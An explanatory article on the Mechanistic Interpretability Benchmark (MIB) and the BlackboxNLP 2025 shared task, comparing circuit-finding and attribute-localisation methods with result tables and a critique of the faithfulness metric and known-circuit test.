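*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a task. The tasks are the John and Mary sentences, arithmetic, questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and school science questions. Only the science questions depend much on stored facts.

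A method ranks all the connections in a model. The researchers then build circuits from the top of the list, starting with 0.1 percent of the connections, and patch everything outside the circuit with activations from a different prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the other prompt. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model. The main score, the circuit-model distance, is the average of |1 − f| over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

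They also trained a small transformer, with 6 layers of 4 heads each, to complete the John and Mary sentences using a prescribed set of connections, so they knew the right circuit. For this model, the score is the AUC for telling true connections from false ones, so higher is better.

| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
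| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| With integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| With integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The integrated-gradients versions repeat attribution patching at five points between the two prompts and average the slopes. Interpolating the model's inputs takes five passes in total, while interpolating activations takes five per layer. Mueller and colleagues recommend the input version as the best overall. Information flow routes, which compare vectors without intervening on the model, usually did worse than the gradient methods.

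Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than attribution patching, which approximates it, in three of the four columns. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Neither reason fully explains the AUC of 0.28. Random errors would push the score towards 0.5, whereas reversing this ranking would give 0.72, so something systematic seems to have placed true connections near the bottom of the ranking.

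The circuit-model distance is also not very informative about very small circuits. It gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so circuits with up to 1 percent of the connections get only a hundredth of the weight. A method that recovered nothing at 1 percent and everything at 2 percent would score about 0.015, better than most of the results in the table. The measure is therefore good for detecting failures but poor for determining which method finds the smallest set of components.

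The known circuit is also a limited test. The small transformer performs a single task with names that appear in the prompt, so it has no store of facts and few unrelated abilities that use the same components. A method that finds this circuit may still fail to pick out one fact among millions in a full-sized model.

### Finding one attribute of a city

A separate part of the benchmark is closer to factual knowledge. For prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of", a method must find the part of a hidden vector that represents the city's continent, country or language. The test replaces that part with its value for another city. The answer should change if the prompt asks about the chosen attribute and stay the same otherwise. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

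| Part of the vector replaced | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Selected individual numbers | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Directions trained with a non-linear function | 89 | 79 | 79 |

Replacing the whole vector did badly because it changes all three attributes together. Learned directions did better than individual dimensions of the vector, which suggests that the attributes don't line up with single dimensions. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than individual dimensions.

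The last row comes from a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit methods from three teams and two methods for hidden vectors from one team. For circuits, averaging the rankings of several methods or discarding connections with inconsistent effects often improved on the earlier results, but no method was best on every measure. A method that scored whole paths through the network had a distance of 0.02 for names in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. The organizers did not compare running times, and the teams left many combinations of model and task untested.

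The gains from non-linear functions are harder to interpret. Arad and colleagues cite evidence that a flexible enough function can find almost any variable in a network, even one the network does not use. Probes with too much capacity have the same problem. The simpler of the two winning functions did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues still call for further controls to establish whether the attributes were already in the model or came from training the functions.
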